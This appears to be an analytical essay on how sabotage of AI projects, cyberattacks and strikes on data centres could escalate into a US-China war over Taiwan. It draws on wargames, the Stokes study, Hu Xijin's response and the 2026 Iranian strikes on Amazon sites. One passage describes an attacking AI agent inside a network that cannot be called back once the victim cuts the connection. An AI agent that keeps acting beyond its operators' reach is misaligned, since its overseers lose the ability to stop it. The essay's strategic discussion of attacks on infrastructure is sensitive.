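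Reversible attacks, such as locking a data centre's computers and offering to unlock them later, are not necessarily safer than destructive ones. Fischerkeller argues that a state gains the advantage in a crisis by leaving its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster. If the attacker can easily undo its attack, it also has a way out, so the opponent may wait for it to back down.

Losing access after an attack would also matter more in a long campaign. If a project needed another 18 months and each cyber weapon worked for six, a saboteur would need at least three, one after another. Hidden access can last longer than the tools that exploit it, as Volt Typhoon showed, but the project's owner would search for it much harder after the first attack. Borghard and Lonergan accept that high stakes can tempt a state to use its access before the defenders close it off.

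Timing could make even a small operation look threatening. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) reports that earlier research found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, but warns that a state might mistake spying for preparation for an attack and attack first. According to *Cyber Escalation Scenarios* (2026), an online analysis, US Cyber Command disabled Iranian communications and sensors before American strikes landed on 28 February 2026. If a large Chinese computing site failed while American forces were moving towards Taiwan, PLA officers would have a recent example to suggest that strikes might follow.

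AI agents could weaken another source of restraint, the time it takes to prepare an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that AI could increase the number of attacks, and that governments might let less qualified AI agents make decisions because they are faster. If each operation independently had a 0.5% chance of provoking a military response, the risk of at least one such response would be about 5% for ten operations and 63% for 200. The same paper notes that easier cyberattacks could make cyber retaliation more attractive, which would keep more of the fighting off the battlefield.

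An agent may also be hard to call back. If the victim disconnects the network to contain the damage, an agent already inside may never receive an order to stop. The attacker's government could then appear to be continuing an operation it had agreed to end.

American policy may also change. In testimony to Congress, Harding (2026) urged the government to declare that cyberattacks count as attacks if they endanger life, health or safety. This would probably not cover sabotage of a training run, but it could cover an attack on a power plant that supplied both a data centre and a hospital. If the government adopted this policy, its past restraint would be a poor guide to how it would respond.

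### The evidence for each step of the ladder

The evidence becomes much thinner towards the top of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose:

| Step | What the evidence supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Rivals spy on each other constantly without going to war | Cases in which a state found spies in an AI project during a mobilization |
| Covert sabotage | Responses have usually been limited, and deniability may make them milder but more likely | Cases in which the victim thought its survival depended on the target |
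| Overt cyberattack | States have answered with cyberattacks, sanctions or diplomatic measures, not conventional force | Attacks above level six, and any attack in a crisis between nuclear-armed equals |
| Kinetic strikes | Cyber incidents offer almost no guidance, since the known military responses were against non-state groups | Strikes by one nuclear power on another's AI data centres |
| Broader hostilities | Wargames suggest that confidence in a cyber weapon can encourage wider attacks | Any real case that began with AI sabotage |

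More games could fill some of these gaps. Harding and colleagues want to vary separately how many people die, how certain the culprit's identity is and how strong the adversary is. Replacing the Chicago water plant with an AI data centre, and the poisoned residents with a lost training run, would test whether American officials see such sabotage as a setback for a company or as the first attack in a war over Taiwan.

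## Strikes on data centres and attacks on the Chinese mainland

A missile strike on a data centre would lack most of the features that have kept cyber conflict limited. The owner would know at once that it was an attack, and would usually know who was responsible. The strike might kill people, and the attacker could not undo it.

An American strike on a Chinese data centre would also be an attack on the mainland, perhaps before any war had begun. American planners have argued for years about whether to attack the mainland even in a full war over Taiwan, when doing so might save American ships and aircraft. Striking a data centre would not help the forces around Taiwan unless the PLA was using the site.

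### The debate over hitting the mainland

In a war over Taiwan, China's aircraft and missiles would mostly be based on the mainland, and an invasion fleet would load at ports there. If American forces did not strike these targets, they would have to stop each missile and aircraft after launch, which is usually harder than destroying it on the ground. AirSea Battle, a concept that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments published in 2010, therefore included attacks on missile launchers, sensors and command networks inside China.

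In 2012, T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, proposed a strategy called "Offshore Control", in which the United States would cut off China's seaborne trade from a distance and stay out of Chinese airspace to reduce the risk of nuclear war. But economic pressure works slowly, and China might take Taiwan before the strategy had much effect.

The best-known test of these ideas is a wargame that the Washington think tank CSIS described in *The First Battle of the Next War* (January 2023). Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Chinese missiles destroyed most of those aircraft on the ground, which seems to support attacking the launchers. The three researchers still advised the United States not to plan on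 striking the mainland, because the president might refuse permission for fear of escalation with a nuclear power. They wanted more long-range anti-ship missiles instead, which bombers can fire at an invasion fleet from a safer distance.

Their advice is partly about reliability. A force that can win only by bombing the mainland is of little use if the president refuses to order it, as Truman did during the Korean War. He did not let American aircraft bomb air bases in Manchuria, although enemy pilots were flying from them and China did not yet have nuclear weapons.

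Later CSIS games suggest that the nuclear risk depends on what Chinese leaders fear losing as well as where strikes land. *Confronting Armageddon* (December 2024) reports 15 games about nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, in which the pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese teams faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. A limited strike on a data centre might not create that fear by itself, but it could if Chinese leaders shared Hendrycks and Khoja's view that losing the race to superintelligence would mean losing their country's independence. In 2025 CSIS ran another 26 games, about a Chinese blockade, and found the pressure to escalate hard to contain even in a blockade. An American strike on a data centre at that stage would extend the conflict to the mainland while both governments might still be looking for a settlement.

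Attacks on a nuclear power's home territory do not always lead to nuclear war. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked air bases on each other's territory, and the fighting stopped after four days. But the United States and other governments were pressing both countries to stop, and no outside power would have comparable influence over Washington and Beijing.

China's nuclear forces have also grown since the debate began. A CSIS collection reprinted by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a rapid expansion of China's nuclear, conventional, space and cyber capabilities over the past decade. The Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 600s in 2024 and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy, so Chinese leaders should have less reason to panic if missiles hit the mainland. But a larger arsenal also gives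 them more ways to use a few nuclear weapons while keeping enough in reserve to deter full-scale American retaliation.

### How conventional strikes could threaten nuclear forces

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, weapons or communications, so that an attack on one also endangers the other. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examined this danger in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). To win a conventional war, the United States might attack Chinese submarines, missile forces, air defences and command networks, and some of these attacks could also weaken China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Talmadge argued that Chinese leaders might then consider using those weapons while they still could, especially if they already suspected that Washington had aims beyond defending Taiwan.

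James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, focused on warning and communications systems in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). A country might disable an enemy's radar or satellite because it helps guide conventional missiles. If the same system also warns of nuclear attack, the enemy may think a nuclear strike is coming, a risk Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Some Chinese weapons pose a similar problem. The DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so American forces hunting the missiles that threaten Guam could unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear force.

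Chinese strategists seem less worried than Talmadge. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that most of these strategists thought a conventional war with the United States was unlikely to become nuclear. This suggests that Beijing does not plan to use nuclear weapons early, but Chinese leaders might therefore take risks in a conventional war that they would avoid if they shared those fears.

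Most commercial data centres presumably have nothing to do with nuclear weapons, and an attack on one or two of them would be far smaller than the campaign Talmadge describes. The danger would come mainly from what American forces did to reach the data centres. If they first had to disable air defences and command posts, they might damage systems that China also uses to detect a nuclear attack. China has encouraged companies to build data centres in its western regions, some of which contain new fields of nuclear missile silos. Chinese officers watching American missiles cross the coast could not be sure where the missiles were going or what they carried, and would learn that the attack was small only after it was over.

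Cyberattacks carry a similar danger, but defenders usually have some time to investigate a network intrusion, whereas they may have only minutes to assess a missile.

### What Stokes proposed

Until recently, few American analysts had discussed in public what would justify bombing a Chinese AI project. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), does so in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices the American and Chinese governments would face in four phases: while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to reach it, when only one has it, and when both do.

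The study's formal recommendations are milder than the headlines about it. Stokes wants the US government to run an exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI technology if China develops AGI first. CNAS does not mention strikes in its summary, but it warns that the AGI race could increase the risk of military conflict.

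Stokes goes further in the body of the study, where he considers what would happen if China made a surprise breakthrough, perhaps helped by its strength in robotics, and was about to reach AGI or had already done so. He wants the government to examine its options for diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and physical force, including preventive strikes on the data centres that would train or run the Chinese system. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

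Stokes considers bombing riskier than cyberattacks. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", but that bombing would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes him as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war.

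Some of Stokes's other conclusions weaken the case for that option. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. If so, an attacker would risk nuclear war to prevent what might be a modest advantage. He also warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, in which case officials might never get the clear evidence he wants them to define in advance.

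Suppose US leaders were 70% sure that they had found the right data centres, 70% sure that China would otherwise reach AGI first, and 70% sure that a strike would delay China long enough. If these judgements were independent, the strike would have about a 34% chance of achieving its purpose (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but the United States would have attacked the Chinese mainland whether or not the strike worked.

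Stealing the technology looks better than bombing the data centres, because it would let the United States catch up without destroying anything, and a failed attempt would only cause another spying scandal. Stokes notes that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organized to steal technological secrets, but rebuilding that ability would be much less dangerous than preparing to bomb the sites.

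### Reactions in the United States and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, an American non-profit, said that any such strike would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres over how they "might or might not be used in the future". His objection is strongest against a preventive strike, since a data centre that could train AGI may well be doing something else. It is weaker if an AGI system already exists and is attacking other countries, but by then the owner could have copied the weights elsewhere, so a strike on one site might come too late.

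Chinese commentators reacted angrily. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. It added that a think-tank study is not a US government decision. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German site WinFuture, reports that Chinese state media likened the idea to terrorism, but does not name the outlets.

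The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, in the column *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026). Hu argues that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He says it should also strike targets in the United States itself, if necessary with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

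Hu says that he does not want a war and that a firm threat is the best way to prevent one. He thinks Washington might attack if it expected China not to respond in kind. Such a threat would weaken MAIM if the other side believed it, as would the American warnings of a nuclear reply to cyberattacks.

Hu has retired from his newspaper and writes as a private commentator, so the column is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. He says that officials do not discuss such scenarios in public. Despite the controversy, Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue later in September. Even so, Chinese officers who had read about Stokes's proposal would find it easier to believe that the first American missile of a Taiwan crisis was part of a plan to destroy China's AI industry. American officers who had read Hu might expect Chinese missiles to follow and want to destroy the launchers first.

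### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

Iran attacked American-owned data centres in March 2026, before Stokes and Hu argued about a hypothetical attack. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February and had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026).

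On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon warned within days that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon groups its Emirati data centres into three zones, two of which went offline. Banking and payments were among the services that failed, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

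Iran hit Amazon's sites in the two countries several more times during the war, according to *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware). On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon said it was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for restoring service.

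The damage has lasted much longer than the effects of most cyberattacks, such as the brief power cuts in Ukraine in 2015. A government that wanted to delay an AI project by six months might therefore find a physical strike more dependable than malware. But the customers recovered, and an AI company could also continue if it had copies of its weights and enough chips at other sites. Moving a frontier training run is much harder than moving a bank's records, though, because few other sites have enough spare chips.

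The case also shows that a government may treat a commercial cloud company as a military target. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It did not say it wanted to slow American progress towards AGI. That motive is closer to one a PLA commander might have in a war over Taiwan than to the motive for sabotage under MAIM. It is not clear that the strikes impeded American operations.

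Iran's drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf are very limited evidence of whether such a strike would start a war, because American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran. Nobody can separate a response to the loss of the data centres from the rest of that campaign. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and the data centres were in smaller countries that host American companies, not in the United States. If China attacked an American data centre before any fighting over Taiwan, the US government would have to decide whether to go to war at all, which it did not have to do after the Gulf attacks.

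In response to the strikes, the Emirates are considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want the leading AI powers to agree not to protect their largest sites in this way. But a company that has watched drones destroy a competitor's buildings has a commercial reason to do it, and the agreement would be difficult to keep if every war gave companies another reason to harden their sites.

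### Chinese attacks on American data centres

China would find it harder than the United States to carry out a recognizably conventional strike on its rival's home territory. American bombers and submarines carry conventional missiles and can operate close enough to China to use them. To reach Texas or Virginia quickly, China would usually use an intercontinental missile, and Delaney doubts that Americans would know such a missile was non-nuclear. Hu's proposal to replace the nuclear warheads on some of these missiles with conventional ones would not solve this, because American satellites would detect a launch within minutes but could not show what the missile carried. The president would have about half an hour to decide whether to believe a Chinese assurance that it was not nuclear.

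Beijing could announce in peacetime that it had built conventional versions of the missiles and show where it based them. This might reassure Washington if China fired only one or two, though American officials would still have to consider that China might be lying. A larger attack would look more like an attempt to disable American nuclear forces. Officials would probably suspect such an attempt if the missiles came during a confrontation over Taiwan, when China would have an obvious reason to disable those forces.

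Sabotage by agents inside the United States would avoid the missile problem. Stokes includes physical infiltration among the ways a country that is behind might sabotage the leader, and a fire at a data centre could pass for an accident. But if investigators traced it to Beijing, the attack would be harder to excuse than malware, especially if it killed someone. It could also make American leaders less reluctant to hit the mainland, because it would remove the main political argument for sparing Chinese territory, which is that China has spared American territory.

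As Hu suggests, China could more easily attack American-owned data centres in Asia, much as Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Such a strike would be less likely to look like a nuclear attack on the United States, though some of China's regional missiles can also carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. But it would involve the host country. A missile strike on a data centre in Japan would be an attack on a US treaty ally. American forces would need Japan's bases to defend Taiwan, and the attack might make the Japanese government much more willing to let them fight from there.

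It would also do little to stop an American bid for superintelligence, since American companies have most of their largest AI sites at home. To set back a leading American project by physical force, Beijing would have to attack the United States itself or the Taiwanese factories that supply its chips.

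## AI red lines added to Taiwan red lines

Hu Xijin wants China to treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war, which would add a red line to those Beijing has already drawn over Taiwan. MAIM also requires new red lines, because a state that intends to sabotage dangerous AI projects must tell its rivals which projects it considers dangerous. With both sets of red lines in force, a dispute over AI could trigger the response a government had prepared for a dispute over Taiwan, or the reverse.

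### What a red line needs

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: a state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, its rival must be able to see the crossing, and both must know in advance where the line is. The rival must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain, and the state's leaders must care about both.

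Red lines also work only if respecting them leaves a government better off, because a government that expects to be attacked either way has little reason to hold back. Under MAIM, a country that kept its AI projects below the line would need some confidence that nobody would sabotage them anyway and that its rival was holding back too. Abecassis recommends research on combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

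Abecassis uses Taiwan as an example of how deterrence works. The United States has never formally declared a red line there, but the implicit red line is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. China could hardly hide an invasion fleet, and its leaders know that the response could include American military intervention and severe economic damage. A quarantine would be a harder case for deterrence, because Beijing could tighten it gradually.

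### The lines around Taiwan

China set out its own red lines in Article 8 of the National People's Congress's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005), which gives three conditions for using "non-peaceful means". The examples below come mostly from *Talking Points*, the edited text of a 2025 talk by Bing Ling, a law professor at the University of Sydney.

| Condition in Article 8 | What would probably meet it | What is unclear |
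|---|---|---|
| Supporters of independence bring about Taiwan's secession | A formal declaration of independence | A new name or flag, or a court ruling that Taiwan no longer claims the mainland |
| A major incident occurs that would lead to secession | American recognition of Taiwan as a state, or the arrival of American troops | Whether a few military advisers would count |
| The possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted | No particular event | When Chinese leaders would give up hope, and on what evidence |

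Even the first condition is less clear than it looks. Taiwan's last two presidents have repeatedly said the island is already independent, and Beijing has not treated this as secession. Ling calls the third condition "very wide and ambiguous" but does not expect China to use it for now. Beijing's 2022 white paper on Taiwan gave separatism and foreign interference as reasons for using force, and did not suggest China was losing hope of peaceful unification.

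The response is vague too, since "non-peaceful means" could be anything from a blockade to an invasion. In the English translation, the state "shall" use them, but the Chinese verb, *de*, usually means "may" in legal writing. China's cabinet and its Central Military Commission make the decision and report to the legislature afterwards, so foreign governments could not count on a public debate to warn them.

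Song Tao, who heads Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, calls the Anti-Secession Law a "clear red line", according to the Taipei Times (2025). An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) argues that Beijing deliberately made the law's terms ambiguous to keep its discretion. The legal scholar Jacques deLisle, in a CSIS report reprinted by The Republic of Agora, thinks that by writing a law against secession rather than one for unification, Beijing also avoided having to set a timetable. Days after the law passed, a commentary in the Taipei Times (2005) warned that such unclear lines could draw China and the United States into a war that neither wanted.

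The law also promises Taiwan a high degree of autonomy after peaceful unification, encourages trade and travel, and offers talks "on an equal footing", even about the island's political status. In July 2026 a Beijing spokesman still said the law both deters separatism and promotes peaceful relations, according to Xinhua's *Mainland spokesperson slams Lai Ching-te's remarks on anti-secession, ethnic unity laws* (2026). But several contributors to the CSIS report think China has moved towards coercion. In 2024, as Lin and Lai note in *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, Beijing cited the law when it announced 22 articles on punishing leaders and advocates of independence as criminals.

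Along with these vague lines, American ambiguity about defending Taiwan has discouraged Taipei as well as Beijing, because Taiwanese leaders considering a declaration of independence cannot count on American help. Taiwan has not declared independence and China has not invaded in the 21 years since the law passed. Ambiguity may not be the only reason, because most people in Taiwan prefer the status quo and the PLA was probably too weak to invade for much of that time.

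Chinese scholars disagree about how much ambiguity remains. In China Youth Daily (2026), Zheng Zhenqing of Tsinghua University argues that Trump's personal remarks against Taiwanese independence have become a political commitment between the United States and China. Wang Yingjin of Renmin University replies, in effect, that the ambiguity remains, and expects American arms sales and contacts with Taiwan to continue. If Zheng's view prevailed in Beijing, Chinese leaders might see the next arms sale as a broken promise, even though Washington saw it as normal policy.

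### The proposed line for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the red line at an intelligence recursion, which they distinguish from research in which AI only assists people. They calculate that even if a recursion made research only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

Abecassis objects that a government that waited for this would be acting "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The same AI agents that write ordinary software for a company might be able to take over its research without a new building or more chips. Rivals would then have very little time between a use of AI they accepted and one that threatened them.

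They might also fail to notice the change. Arnold showed how poorly governments can observe algorithmic progress. Abecassis adds that a developer can get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge this progress from a distance. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after the main training run.

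Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks the plan to obtain them by threatening sabotage is circular. The threat is convincing only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, and Taiwan would be an obvious target for Beijing, though Abecassis compares this kind of threat to blackmail.

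Abecassis prefers earlier red lines that outsiders could monitor, such as limits on advanced chipmaking or on how much computing power a country concentrates in data centres. Such limits would delay some of AI's benefits. A limit on chipmaking would also involve Taiwan in the AI dispute, because a government enforcing it would have to pressure TSMC's fabs.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise lines. Besides the American warnings about cyberattacks, they cite laws that require people to act "reasonably", which influence behaviour even though nobody has defined the word exactly. They concede that a line at "AGI" would be too vague, but think that inspections, once states agreed to them, could support earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

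Vague red lines have coexisted with peace in the Taiwan Strait, which gives some support to the case for vague red lines on AI. But the vagueness there has mostly concerned how governments would respond to an event everyone could see, such as an invasion or a declaration of independence. Governments might not even agree that an intelligence recursion had happened. The legal comparison has a similar weakness. Courts settle what was reasonable, and people learn from the rulings, but China and the United States have no court to decide whether an AI company has automated its research.

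### How close the line is in late 2026

AI agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments at leading AI companies, and sometimes propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, this is still AI-assisted research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

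Other evidence suggests the line is approaching quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be as low as 1.1 times or as high as 2.9, depending on the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a simple extrapolation, full automation could be less than a year away.

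METR's work also shows how hard the line would be to police. Its team saw private data and interviewed about 15 employees, yet much of the most important evidence still had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of what the team had found most informative. A Chinese analyst without spies in the company would therefore know much less. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

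Better tests may not settle such questions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, even in publicly released models. A company could also keep a few employees to approve the results and truthfully deny that its research was fully autonomous, while Beijing might regard the project as effectively a recursion.

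### How the two sets of lines could interact

A single act could cross both kinds of red line. If the United States sent troops to guard TSMC's fabs during a crisis, the deployment would probably meet the second condition of Article 8, and Beijing might also see it as an attempt to secure chips for a bid for superintelligence. Even a recursion in Texas could affect Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed it would soon enable the United States to defeat any attack on the island, they might conclude that peaceful unification was no longer possible, which would meet the third condition.

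A response to the crossing of one red line could cross another. If China quarantined Taiwan to stop an American AI project, Washington would have to respond to the quarantine whatever it decided about the project. American sabotage of a Chinese project could put Beijing in a similar position. *China has laid out its red lines; what are America's?* (Garekar, 2026) reports that China's ambassador in Washington listed four red lines in September 2026: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's development path and system, and its "development rights". Beijing could easily argue that disabling a Chinese AI project violated the last of these. Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center, says the United States has not stated its own red lines as clearly. Washington might therefore cross one of China's stated red lines while enforcing an AI red line it had never announced.

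Bargaining could also link the disputes over AI and Taiwan. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the two leaders met. Xi also warned there of "great turbulence" over Taiwan, according to ABC News. If Trump cancelled the $14 billion arms package in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, and China later expelled the inspectors, Washington might revive the sale, which would turn a dispute about AI into one about Taiwan. Taipei might have little warning. Hours before the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting appeared, Taiwan's government had said that the island was not the focus of the talks, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026).

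If the AI and Taiwan red lines each have a 3% chance of being crossed in any year, and the two are independent, the chance of both being crossed in the same year is 0.09% (0.03 × 0.03), or about once in 1,100 years. If crossing the AI line raises the chance of crossing the Taiwan line to 30%, the chance of both rises to 0.9% (0.03 × 0.30), or about once in 110 years.

The total risk over Taiwan rises much less, from 3% to about 3.8% a year, because in most years nobody crosses the AI line. But AI companies are approaching that line so fast that the assumed 3% yearly chance of crossing it may be too low. If the chance were 20%, with the other assumptions unchanged, both lines would be crossed in 6% of years and the total risk over Taiwan would be 8.4% a year.

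### Whether the connection would make governments careful

These figures assume that leaders behave the same way whether or not the red lines are connected. If leaders knew that a clash over AI could lead to war over Taiwan, they might take more care to avoid both. In the example with two 3% risks, the connection would make the Taiwan Strait safer overall if it reduced the chance of a Taiwan crossing in ordinary years from 3% to below about 2.2%.

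The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 offers some support for this. President Kennedy began with a naval blockade partly because he feared that if he bombed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba, the Soviet Union might seize West Berlin. A trade across regions also helped, with the United States secretly agreeing to remove its own missiles from Turkey. China and the United States at least have practice discussing Taiwan, and Zheng thinks their frequent summits have made them better at managing the risks there. They could also use these summits to explain which AI projects each would consider dangerous.

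But Kennedy was deciding whether to order an attack, and he knew what the order would mean. An AI company could cross a red line by automating the last few tasks in its research, without asking the president and perhaps without realizing that Beijing would see it that way. Fear of a war over Taiwan would restrain the company only if the government knew how far the work had gone and was prepared to stop it.

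## Misreading an AI breakthrough and a mobilization at the same time

Large Chinese exercises near Taiwan have become familiar. But if an American company had just automated its AI research, officials in Washington might fear that the next exercise would turn into an invasion. They could reason that Beijing had little time left to take the island before American AI made an invasion hopeless. Chinese leaders might also think it was their last chance, and they could act more easily with a fleet already at sea.

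A military build-up would also change how governments interpreted events at AI companies. If Chinese ships were gathering around Taiwan, American officials might mistake an ordinary data-centre failure for the first attack in a war, especially if the site shared a power supply with a naval base. A Chinese training run that had attracted little attention before the build-up might look like a rush to finish a military planning system before the fighting began.

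A halt in publishing could also mislead them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one. Flyorov was right, but in a Taiwan crisis AI companies might stop publishing only because they feared hackers, and a foreign analyst could easily infer a breakthrough that had not happened.

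James Acton, who has studied the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces, thinks the fear of falling behind could lead to nuclear war. He told Joshua Keating, for *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), that if better use of AI let the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

### Seeing what one expects

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why sensible officials misjudge other states. Most evidence about another government is ambiguous, so people interpret it using what they already believe. Jervis thought this could be reasonable. Scientists also keep a good theory when one measurement contradicts it, and an official who reconsidered everything with each new report would never reach a view. But it means that two officials with opposite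 beliefs can each take the same report as confirmation.

People also interpret a message in light of what is already on their minds, which psychologists call an evoked set. This may help explain why American forces believed the false report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The report circulated during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*), when American officers had good reason to watch for nuclear cargo in the Middle East. Keating writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026) that military planes were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. The public account relies on anonymous sources and does not explain how the analyst used AI.

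Keating blames automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's reports and overlook problems it has not flagged. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. A leader with too many reports to read would have to rely even more on expectations.

Jervis also found that governments tend to see a rival as more centralized and better coordinated than it is. If an American company announced a new model on a date it had chosen months earlier to impress investors, while the US Navy was holding an exercise on its own separate schedule, Beijing could easily see the two as parts of one plan.

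Expectations can also make a government too calm. In autumn 1973, Egypt used an exercise to hide its preparations for war. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range weapons, and an alarm that spring had not been followed by an attack. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Officials who remember this will be reluctant to dismiss a Chinese exercise as routine, even when it is.

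### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders were already worried about both a technological breakthrough and a surprise attack. In March, President Reagan had announced a missile defence research programme that, if it succeeded, might leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. American Pershing II missiles, which could hit Soviet territory within minutes, were about to arrive in West Germany. Soviet spies had been looking for signs of a nuclear attack since 1981, under Operation RYAN. In September, a Soviet warning computer had reported an American missile launch, which Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged to be a false alarm.

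During Able Archer, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland prepared some aircraft for nuclear missions. Leonard Perroots, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed this activity but advised against raising the alert level of American forces. In a 1990 report kept secret until 2015, a board of presidential advisers on intelligence concluded that his decision was fortunate but ill-informed, and that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger.

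Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Those who think it was very dangerous cite the aircraft and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain and reported real fear in Moscow. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not expected imminent war. The historian Simon Miles used Eastern bloc records to argue in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the Soviet side knew Able Archer was an exercise.

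If the scare was real, Perroots avoided making it worse without knowing how frightened the Soviets were, and no government can count on such luck. If Miles is right, the case is more encouraging, because a suspicious intelligence service could recognize an exercise it had watched in earlier years. China's drills around Taiwan have become similarly familiar. But no intelligence service has watched a rival automate its AI research, so analysts would have no earlier cases to compare with the signs of a breakthrough.

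### How far an outage should change an official's mind

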